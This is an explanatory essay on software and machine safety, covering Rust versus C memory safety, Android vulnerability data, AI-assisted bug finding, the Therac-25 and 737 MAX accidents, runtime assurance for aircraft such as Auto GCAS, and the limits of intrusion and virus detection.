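C's types do little to prevent memory errors. The following fragment stores a name in 16 bytes of memory, frees that memory, and then uses it again.

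```c
char *name = malloc(16);
strcpy(name, "Alice");
free(name);
char *password = malloc(16);
strcpy(password, "tulip-42");
printf("%s", name);
```

The third line returns the 16 bytes to the *allocator*, the code that hands out memory. The allocator often reuses them for the next request of the same size, so the password may end up where the name was, and the last line would then print it. Using memory after it has been returned is called a *use-after-free*. A C compiler may warn about a case this obvious, but it still produces the program, and in real software the return and the later use can be thousands of lines apart.

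Rust, a language for the same kind of low-level work, prevents this through *ownership*. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the value when its owner goes out of use. Other code can *borrow* the value through a reference, but no reference may outlive the value. Here is a similar mistake in Rust:

```rust
let name = String::from("Alice");
let shown = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{}", shown);
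```

The second line borrows the text, the third frees it, and the fourth prints it through the reference. The *borrow checker*, the part of the compiler that tracks references, detects that the program still uses the reference after the third line and reports an error, so the code doesn't compile. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, it compiles.

Rust also forbids using any other reference to a value while one reference can change it. This prevents a less obvious kind of use-after-free bug. When a list outgrows its memory, the program copies it to a larger block and frees the old one, so an existing reference to an item would point to freed memory. Rust therefore rejects code that extends a list and then uses an earlier reference to one of its items.

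The rule can reject programs that would cause no memory error. In *An alias-based formulation of the borrow checker*, Matsakis (2018) gives an example in which a program puts a reference to a number in a list, adds 1 to the number and then uses the list. His proposed checker records the reference as a *loan* of the number and tracks the loan into the list. The addition violates the loan, so the program doesn't compile. Equivalent C code would run without a memory error, and the list would show the new number. Red Hat Research Quarterly lists such restrictive rules and the effort of learning Rust among the language's drawbacks.

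### Run-time checks and unsafe blocks

Some memory errors depend on data the program receives while running. For example, a file might cause the program to request item 12 of a 10-item list. Rust checks the position against the list's length before the access, unless the compiler can tell that the position is valid. If the check fails, the program *panics*, which usually stops it. This is runtime enforcement, like the bounds checks that CHERI makes in hardware. The check protects the data, but an attacker who can trigger a panic may be able to shut the program down repeatedly.

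An operating system also has to do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. Rust permits them in blocks marked `unsafe`, where a programmer can use raw pointers, which have no borrow or bounds checks. Rust's ordinary checks still apply to everything else in the block.

Programmers usually wrap a small unsafe block in a safe function, and they have to make sure that no caller can use the function to cause a memory error. If they do, the rest of the program can rely on the function without anyone examining its contents. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). For memory safety, those blocks belong to the trusted computing base, as do the compiler and the unsafe parts of Rust's standard library.

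### Why Google left the old code alone

In 2019 memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. Google reported that the share had fallen to 24 percent in 2024, and Vander Stoep put it below 20 percent for 2025. The industry norm is about 70 percent. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common. Google had counted 27 memory-safety flaws by September 2024 and expected 36 for the full year.

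Rust isn't the only reason for the decline in Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities. Much of Android's new code is in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, and Google was working to make its existing C and C++ safer at the same time. Still, the timing of the decline fits the change of languages well.

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, because Google changed the language of new code and left most of the old code in place. Its reason is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. If people find and fix each flaw at a constant rate, and flaws last λ years on average, then of N₀ flaws the number left after t years is

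N(t) = N₀ e^(−t/λ).

Google's simulation uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, so half the flaws disappear every 1.7 years. New code then has about 7.4 (e²) times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source projects, the factor is 3.4.

Suppose a system contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws and its programmers add 400 a year. If flaws go undiscovered for 2.5 years on average, people also find 400 a year, so the total stays at 1,000 even if the programmers patch every flaw that is found. The table shows what happens if they add fewer.

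| Years from now | Still adding 400 a year | Adding 200 a year | Adding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 1,000 | 684 | 368 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 568 | 135 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 509 | 18 |

The oldest code has few flaws left, so rewriting it first removes few of them. In Google's simulation, the number of memory-safety flaws fell substantially even though the amount of memory-unsafe code kept growing.

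The weak point is the assumption that old flaws disappear at a constant rate, because people have to find them and some are much harder to find than others. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, both of which an Anthropic model found in 2026. At a constant rate, with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, only about one flaw in 600 should last 16 years, and one in 49,000 should last 27.

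Two examples out of thousands of finds are consistent with the half-life, since a large enough population will contain a few very old flaws. But they suggest that old code could hold more flaws than the formula predicts, and that AI will expose them to both defenders and attackers. This is a good reason to search old code harder, but not to write new code in C.

### Is Rust a thousand times safer?

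Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Vander Stoep compares this rate with a historical density of about 1,000 per million lines for Android's C and C++, and concludes that Rust has reduced the density more than a thousandfold.

A count of one flaw gives an imprecise rate. At 95 percent confidence, it is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times fewer than in C and C++.

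The age of the code is a more serious problem, because people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. If Google's half-life also applied to Rust, people would have found about 55 percent of the flaws in two-year-old code, so the number found would have to be roughly doubled. The correction would be larger if flaws in Rust take longer to find.

Differences in what the code does and who wrote it are the hardest to correct for. Developers chose which components to write in Rust, and may have chosen those that suited the language. Much of the C and C++ code dates from a time when testing tools were worse. It would be fairer to compare new Rust code with new C++ code in similar components, testing both equally thoroughly.

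There is also a bias in the other direction. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, points out that Rust developers consider a safe function defective if a caller can misuse it to corrupt memory, even if no real program does so. C programmers would usually blame the caller. Rust libraries can therefore receive vulnerability reports for behaviour that would be normal in C.

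Android's figures are strong evidence of a very large reduction in memory-safety flaws, but they don't establish a thousandfold reduction. They are also evidence against the idea that unsafe Rust is as dangerous as C. If it were, the 200,000 lines of unsafe Rust (4% of 5 million) should contain about 200 flaws, based on the density in C and C++.

Rust also seems to have saved Google work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These comparisons use changes of similar size from overlapping groups of Android developers, so they are fairer than the comparison of flaws. But the developers weren't assigned a language at random, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference.

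### The flaw that the allocator stopped

The one potential vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for AVIF images. Its unsafe code could write past the end of a block of memory. Google fixed the bug before any public release, but assigned it a public vulnerability identifier, CVE-2025-48530, so that the fix would get priority.

Even without the fix, an attacker could not have exploited the bug on phones that use Scudo, Android's default allocator. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with *guard pages*, which the program is not allowed to touch. The overflow wrote consecutive bytes, so it hit the guard page before it could reach any other data, and the hardware stopped the program. A bug that let an attacker write to a distant address of their choice could have bypassed the guard page.

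The crash also helped Google find the bug, because an overflow that silently corrupts memory is much harder to notice. But the crash report did not clearly identify the overflow as the cause, which delayed the response. Google has since corrected the reports. Phone makers can still choose a different allocator, and Google is trying to persuade them to make Scudo mandatory.

Scudo is one of several *exploit mitigations*, which leave a bug in place but make it harder to exploit. Another is the *stack canary*, a secret value stored next to a function's return address. An overflow that reaches the address usually changes the canary first, and the program halts when it detects the change. *Control-flow integrity* limits indirect jumps to destinations the program's design allows. Google objects that such measures impose a recurring burden and often force a choice between security and other goals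 such as speed. CVE-2025-48530 shows why Google still keeps some of them for memory-safe code.

### Errors in Rust's own foundations

A bug in Rust's standard library is more worrying than one in an image library, because almost every Rust program depends on the standard library. In November 2026, Bae reported in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had used an AI scanning system to find several memory-safety bugs there. A program with no unsafe code of its own could trigger some of them.

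Bae traces the bugs to three kinds of misplaced trust in the library's unsafe code. Simple hypothetical cases illustrate them:

- **Trusting code not to panic.** A library function takes an item out of a list and calls the user's code to process it. If that code panics halfway, the clean-up routine may free the item twice.
- **Trusting the user's code to be correct.** A user's data source announces 10 items, so the library makes room for 10, but the source then delivers 11.
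- **Trusting the underlying system.** The library asks the operating system to fill a block of memory and believes whatever it reports about the number of bytes it wrote.

Earlier searches had found similar problems. According to Georgia Tech, a tool called Rudra scanned 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, including two in the standard library. Since November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services have run a contest to verify the standard library, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. Like the seL4 kernel, the library is reused widely enough to justify the effort of verifying it.

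The borrow checker has errors too. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude try to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and that the attempt exposed several dozen problems. One is that the compiler accepts a five-line program that borrows an item in a nested array and frees it while calculating the item's position. The compiler has accepted such programs since April 2019. The bug was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar ones.

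Another error, reported in October 2026, is 11 years old. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, explains that a programmer can put a short-lived reference into a structure that should accept only data with no such time limit. The structure's clean-up code can then save the reference in a global list, and the program can read it after the memory has been reused. The Rust project gave the bug high priority but not the highest, reasoning that a bug nobody had found in 11 years could not be very easy to hit. Exploiting it also requires deliberately malicious clean-up code.

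These errors are a small risk for a company that compiles its own employees' code, but they matter much more to a service that runs strangers' Rust programs and relies on the compiler to confine them.

### Finding and patching instead

The main alternative is to keep the old language and remove the bugs. Google describes years of patching, then mitigations, then automated bug-finding such as fuzzing. It considers all of them useful but insufficient, partly because researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in code that has already been fuzzed extensively.

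Language models have made the search for vulnerabilities much more productive. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that their scores on CyberGym, a benchmark of vulnerability finding, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Over six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000.

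Anthropic now offers to send willing projects reports that no human has reviewed. This leaves the checking to the maintainers, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many of them already receive more reports than they can handle. It recommends the service only to projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a smaller campaign, FORGE Lab's search for bugs in the Linux kernel, which is mostly written in C. By November, the 59 reports had led to 38 merged fixes and 33 entries in the vulnerability catalogue. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary local user full control of the machine. These exploits show that some of the bugs were serious, but not how many of them criminals would have used.

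A fix also has to reach users. Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, notes that a bug may be in a library two or three layers below the application. Everyone in between has to adopt the corrected version and publish an update before the application is safe. Until then, an attacker can study the public fix to learn what was wrong.

Some bugs may not be worth the effort. Keles (2026) filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondered, in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, whether bugs that billions of people had never encountered were important. That doubt is reasonable for bugs triggered by accident, but a bug's rarity does not stop an attacker from exploiting it.

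Nobody can rewrite the Linux kernel quickly, so bugs in existing C code must be either found and patched or contained. In new code written in a memory-safe language, the compiler rejects a use-after-free, and the programmer can fix it in a few minutes without a report, review or update. AI makes bugs easier to find, but so far it has done much less to make fixes easier to review and distribute.

### Errors that type-check

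Sergei G searched Rust projects and confirmed 63 findings by reproducing each one. They included panics, inputs that make a program run extremely slowly, and ordinary logic errors. Some did reach memory through unsafe code, for instance when a program truncated a large number to fit a smaller type.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a *logic bug* as a violation of the rules for how software should work, which developers often leave implicit. Kobzol gives the example of an administrator's page that doesn't check whether the visitor is an administrator. The page's code may be memory-safe, but the compiler can't determine who should be allowed to see the page. Programmers can express some of these rules as types, as with the pump's PermittedDose, but someone has to think of the rule first.

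Anthropic tested how much this matters on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Faisal reports that Claude found 11 of them by reviewing the code and eight by trying to prove it correct. When the researchers supplied the invariants that the code should satisfy, the attempted proofs exposed all 21. An invariant chosen with a known bug in mind is a strong hint, so that last result overstates what a developer could expect. Even so, the increase from eight to 21 suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing which invariants the code should satisfy.

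Memory safety guarantees even less about the behavior of a learned policy. A Rust rewrite of the software that runs a neural network would protect its memory, but the network's decisions come from millions of numbers set by training. A network that chooses a fatal dose has numbers of the same type as one that chooses a safe dose, so Rust's type checks would accept both.

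## Runtime safety checks on physical machines: Therac-25, the F-16 and the 737 MAX

A device that measures the radiation dose can tell a fatal dose from a safe one, whatever program chose it. Engineers fitted safety devices like this to dangerous machines long before the machines had computers. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is the best-documented case of a manufacturer leaving them out. Eleven clinics installed one. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and that three of them died of the overdose or its complications.

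### The bug that only blew fuses

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired the electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the resulting radiation. The filter absorbed most of that radiation, so X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A turntable placed the target and filter in the beam's path for X-rays, or a set of magnets to spread the beam for electrons. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a full-strength beam could kill the patient.

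The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam, as well as mechanical interlocks. Its hardware could work without the computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), moved most of this checking to software and chose not to duplicate all the hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number.

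In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, came in for an electron treatment of 180 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. The accident went roughly as follows.

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved on to the end of the form. The software began to set the machine's bending magnets for X-rays, which took about 8 seconds.
2. She went back, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and returned to the end of the form before the 8 seconds were over.
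3. The software looked for changes only while it was setting the first magnet, so it missed the correction and kept the beam settings for X-rays.
4. A separate routine read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, on a spot about a centimetre across. The screen showed a minor fault and a dose far below the prescribed one, probably because the beam was strong enough to saturate the chambers that measured it. The operator, who was used to harmless faults, pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after this accident, a second patient at the hospital received a fatal overdose after the same sequence of keys was entered.

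The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Texas accidents, he found that certain ways of editing the form caused this. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug had only been a nuisance. The Therac-20's good record was evidence about its software and circuits together, but AECL had reused some of the software without the circuits.

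A different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine waited for its set-up to finish, the software repeatedly added 1 to a variable and checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button when the variable was zero, and the patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

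AECL could fix each bug once it was found, but an FDA official wrote that he was not convinced there were no others. The FDA therefore insisted on hardware safety checks. The final modifications included a separate sensor for the turntable's position, which a consultant had recommended in September 1985, and a circuit that shut off the beam after one pulse that was too strong. The old software check on the beam's strength waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a fatal dose.

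An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Texas accidents, which clinics had not yet installed, would have prevented the Yakima accident. This is plausible, because a circuit that measures the beam protects against bugs that nobody has found. But the circuit has to be independent of the software. Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still use.

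### A simple backup for a complex controller

Switching off a radiation machine makes it safe, but an aircraft in flight needs something else to fly it when its main controller misbehaves. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, which combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup that engineers can trust, and a rule that switches control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Engineers call this general approach *runtime assurance*. Crenshaw (2008), one of Sha's students, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

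Aircraft already used the principle in a less general form. Sha (2008) gives the example of an autopilot certified to the highest safety level, A, that takes its steering commands from a flight guidance system too complex to certify above level C.

The obvious alternative is to have several teams write different versions of the controller and let the versions vote. Sha compared the options with a simple model in which a program of complexity C, developed with effort E, runs for a time t without failure with probability

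R = e^(−Ct/E).

The table applies this formula with C = 1 and t = 1. In the second row, three teams share the effort, each version is as complex as the single program, and the versions fail independently. In the third row, half the effort goes into a backup one tenth as complex. That row assumes that the complex controller always fails, which is the worst case, and that the switch always works.

| Arrangement | Probability of no failure, total effort 10 | Probability of no failure, total effort 100 |
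|---|---|---|
| One program | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Three versions and a majority vote | 83.3% | 99.7% |
| Simple backup | 98.0% | 99.8% |

Voting makes the system less reliable when effort is scarce, because each version gets only a third of it. The simple backup does better in both columns. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's paper, Foo also concludes that a simple and reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. The model is crude, and real versions often share mistakes, which would make voting even less reliable. The model's main weakness is that it assumes a perfect switch, since the backup helps only if the system changes over to it in time.

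### When to start braking

A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how to work out the switching rule. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². A monitor measures the distance to the obstacle every 0.2 seconds, and the complex controller holds the speed constant between checks.

To stop from speed v with deceleration a, a car needs v²/(2a) metres, which here is 400/10 = 40. But if the monitor lets the car continue, it cannot intervene until the next check, and by then the car has travelled another 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres. With T for the time between checks and d for the remaining distance, the rule is to brake if

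d ≤ vT + v²/(2a),

which here means at 44 metres or less.

Suppose the monitor checks at 50, 46 and 42 metres. It lets the car continue at the first two checks and brakes at the third, and the car stops 2 metres before the obstacle. If the designer had forgotten the extra 4 metres and set the limit at 40, the monitor would not have braked until the next check, at 38 metres, and the car would have hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

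The rule works because it preserves the invariant that the remaining distance is never less than the stopping distance. If the monitor lets the car continue, more than 44 metres remain, so more than 40 will remain at the next check. Once the car brakes, each metre it travels reduces both distances by one metre. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, as long as the controller holds the car's speed constant. If the controller could accelerate the car at 2 m/s², the car might reach 20.4 m/s before the next check, and the limit would have to rise to about 45.7 metres.

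The proof assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². On a wet road they might manage only 4 m/s², so the car needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor is still set for 5 m/s² and brakes at 42 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. The monitor has followed its rule, and the proof is still valid for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². A designer who assumes 4 m/s² instead has to set the limit at 54 metres. The car will then often brake unnecessarily on a dry road, which may annoy the driver enough to switch the system off.

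### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

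The system locates the aircraft by GPS and scans a stored map of the terrain around its current and predicted path. It uses the scan and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, it takes control at the last instant, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain, and the pilot can override it at any time.

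The timing is worked out in the same way as the car's. Suppose an F-16 dives towards flat ground at 250 m/s and an angle of 30 degrees, so that it loses 125 metres of height every second. If the roll takes one second, the aircraft drops 125 metres during it. Gravity offsets about 1 g of the 5 g pull, and the remaining 4 g bends the path into an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres, during which the aircraft drops about another 210 metres. The system therefore has to act at about 340 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the navigation.

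Acting at the last instant is also the main way to avoid needless activations. An alert pilot who meant to fly low would already have started to pull up at 340 metres, so one who has not is probably in trouble. A system that acted at 1,000 metres would interrupt ordinary low flying, and pilots would learn to distrust it. In AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, a test pilot says the first objective is to do no harm, and the testers also looked for nuisance activations.

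The U.S. Air Force reports that tests of the software, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560, at 95 percent confidence. But the tests were planned, and the pilots knew what to expect.

The record in service is more persuasive. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Neither count is dated, and both may now be too low. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed turn. The system began the recovery, and he regained consciousness in time to help.

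What counts as a "save" is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody knows what the pilot would have done without the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves for a version of the system on the F-22, but Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) describes a disputed case in which the pilot was descending at 9,400 feet per minute. The system sounded a warning at 1,540 feet above sea level, which may well have saved him, but he recovered at 1,430 feet, before the automatic recovery took control. There is much less doubt about the student's case, because he was unconscious.

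Other air forces evidently find the record convincing. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on 2 December 2026 that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit its F-16s with a system of this kind. The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

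### The protection that crashed two airliners

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software that could overrule a pilot. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS monitored the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle became too large in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

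On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off and its reading jumped to about 75 degrees, while the other read about 15. That crash killed 157 people.

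Simple checks on the input would have caught both faults. No airliner climbs after takeoff at an angle of attack of 75 degrees, so a test for plausible values would have rejected the Ethiopian reading. The Lion Air reading was wrong by a constant amount and might have passed that test, but comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error.

MCAS's mistaken activations were deadly because they pushed an aircraft that was already low after take-off towards the ground. If Auto GCAS activates by mistake, the aircraft levels its wings and climbs, which usually takes it away from danger. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter a mistaken MCAS activation, so the system's safety depended on the people it was meant to protect. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and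 landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched it off, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. When they turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than a few degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the controls. A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the aircraft loses the protection MCAS provides. That is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

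### What the aviation standard requires

The standards organization ASTM International has turned such lessons into requirements for designers in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, which is mainly for unmanned aircraft. The standard applies the Simplex idea to any "complex function" that engineers have not developed to the usual aviation standards, and its examples include commercial software and machine learning. A worked example on ground collision avoidance treats the pilot as the untrusted component.

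F3269 requires four trusted components. An *input manager* checks the data, a *safety monitor* determines when to intervene, a *recovery function* serves as the backup, and a *switch* connects either the complex function or the backup to the aircraft. The designer must also set an outer limit, called the *predefined bounds*, and an inner limit, called the *trigger threshold*. The monitor intervenes at the inner limit, and crossing the outer limit counts as a failure of the whole system. In the car example, the outer limit is the obstacle and the inner limit is 44 metres from it.

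The accidents and the car suggest four conditions for a runtime check to work, and F3269 has requirements that correspond to each.

| Condition | What F3269 requires | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors can measure how close the system is to danger | Define the bounds, and check all data for consistency | MCAS reacts to a stall that isn't happening |
| The model of the machine is accurate enough | Work out where the monitor and the backup are effective, and use the system only there | The car hits the obstacle on a wet road |
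| There is enough time to act | Account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery | The Therac-25 shuts off its beam after 0.3 seconds |
| There is a safe state to fall back to | Have a backup that is ready when selected and keeps the system within its bounds | A pain pump stops, and its needle clots |

The second requirement is the most demanding. For each backup i, the designer computes the set Rᵢ of situations in which engineers can show in advance that the backup keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor j, the designer computes the set Mⱼ of situations in which it can detect misbehaviour. The system's *coverage* is then

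(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

The system covers a situation only if at least one monitor and at least one backup work in it. For instance, a ground-collision monitor might work wherever it has a terrain map, while its backup, a climbing manoeuvre, works only above a certain speed. The system then doesn't cover slow flight, even where the monitor can detect the approaching ground, so the designer has to keep the aircraft from flying that slowly or add a backup that works at low speed.

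F3269 is less strict about needless activations. It recommends, but does not require, an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures to prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the backup. This is questionable, because the MCAS crashes began with false alarms. The mandatory checks on input data would probably have prevented those crashes, but a monitor with too cautious a threshold can raise false alarms even when its data is perfect.

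Under the standard, designers can change the complex function after certification with little or no change to the approval, because the safety argument depends on the trusted parts. For the same reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend external guards for machine-learning components, which they regard as untrusted black boxes. Such a guard is easiest to build when a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, define the danger. A guard for a car's camera software is harder to build, because it may itself need machine learning to recognize a pedestrian.

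## Intrusion detection and endpoint security

No sensor measures how close a computer network is to a break-in, whereas an aircraft's height and speed show how close it is to hitting the ground. An intruder who has stolen an accountant's password opens the same files with the same commands as the accountant, and a reference monitor correctly allows every access. Intrusion detection systems instead search records of logins, commands and network connections for evidence that something is wrong. They usually send alarms to a person, who has to decide whether each one is real.

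### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* distinguishes two strategies. *Signature detection* looks for patterns described in advance, such as a byte sequence from a known virus. It is efficient but works poorly on attacks nobody has described yet. *Anomaly detection* treats anything unusual for a particular user or computer as suspect. It can catch new attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate access that are hard to write down as rules, but much unusual behaviour is innocent.

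Dorothy Denning, then at SRI International, published the standard model of anomaly detection in 1987. The computer writes an *audit record* of each action, which includes who did what, to which object and when. From these records, the detector builds a profile of each user's normal behaviour. One of Denning's tests keeps the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of some daily quantity, and raises an alarm for a new value x if

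|x − μ| > dσ,

where the operator chooses d. A general theorem, Chebyshev's inequality, guarantees that a user whose habits don't change will exceed this limit with a probability of at most 1/d². For d = 4 that is about 6 percent. The real figure is usually much lower, but the theorem promises nothing better.

Suppose the accountant opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and d is 4, so the alarm goes off above 80 files. A thief who uses her password to copy 3,000 files in an afternoon triggers it. If he copies 10 a day, her account's total stays below 80 nearly every day, and he has all 3,000 in ten months. The detector also keeps updating its profile, and once it has adjusted to a mean of 50, the alarm goes off only above 90 and he can copy more. An attacker can thus train the detector to treat his activities as normal, which Axelsson lists among the weaknesses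 of anomaly detection.

### Why no program recognises every virus

Signatures are also limited because, as Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, no program can examine other programs and always determine correctly which of them are viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly modified copy of itself.

If a perfect detector, D, existed, a programmer could write a program, CV, that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of what D predicts.

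- If D answers that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
- If D answers that CV is not a virus, CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

Observing what programs do, instead of reading their code, doesn't remove the problem of telling malicious programs from legitimate ones. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits Cohen's definition of a virus, but its behaviour is legitimate.

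The proof applies only to a detector that must be right about every program. Cohen points out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, but that an attacker can write a virus to evade any particular detector. If a scanner looks for a file that begins with 1234567, the attacker can change that to 123456. Cohen also sketched a virus that inserts random, harmless statements into each new copy, so no two copies need look alike.

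Evans (2017) comments in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Rust's compiler also can't classify every program correctly, so it rejects some harmless ones. An antivirus product can't be as strict, because its users can't rewrite a program that it wrongly blocks. A company can avoid the problem by allowing only programs on an approved list, but that is runtime enforcement, and someone has to maintain the list.

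### The arithmetic of false alarms

Axelsson showed that false alarms usually limit a detector's usefulness more than the attacks it misses. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, and each affects 10 records, so 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an attack. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

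P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)].

If we group the records in tens, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both, but also raises an alarm for one innocent event in 100,000, produces about one false alarm a day, so about two in three of its alarms are real.

| False alarms per innocent event | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real, if the detector catches every intrusion | Alarms that are real, if it catches 70% |
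|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

The detector in the last row correctly classifies 99.9 percent of innocent events, but about 98 percent of its alarms are false. Catching more intrusions hardly helps. In the first row, raising the detection rate from 70 to 100 percent increases the share of alarms that are real only from 58 to 67 percent. Ten times as many false alarms would then reduce that share to 17 percent.

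Axelsson expected people to ignore such a system long before they ran out of time to check its alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but research on operators in power stations and factories suggested that most lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. Burglars have long taken advantage of this, and Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice to tamper with an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

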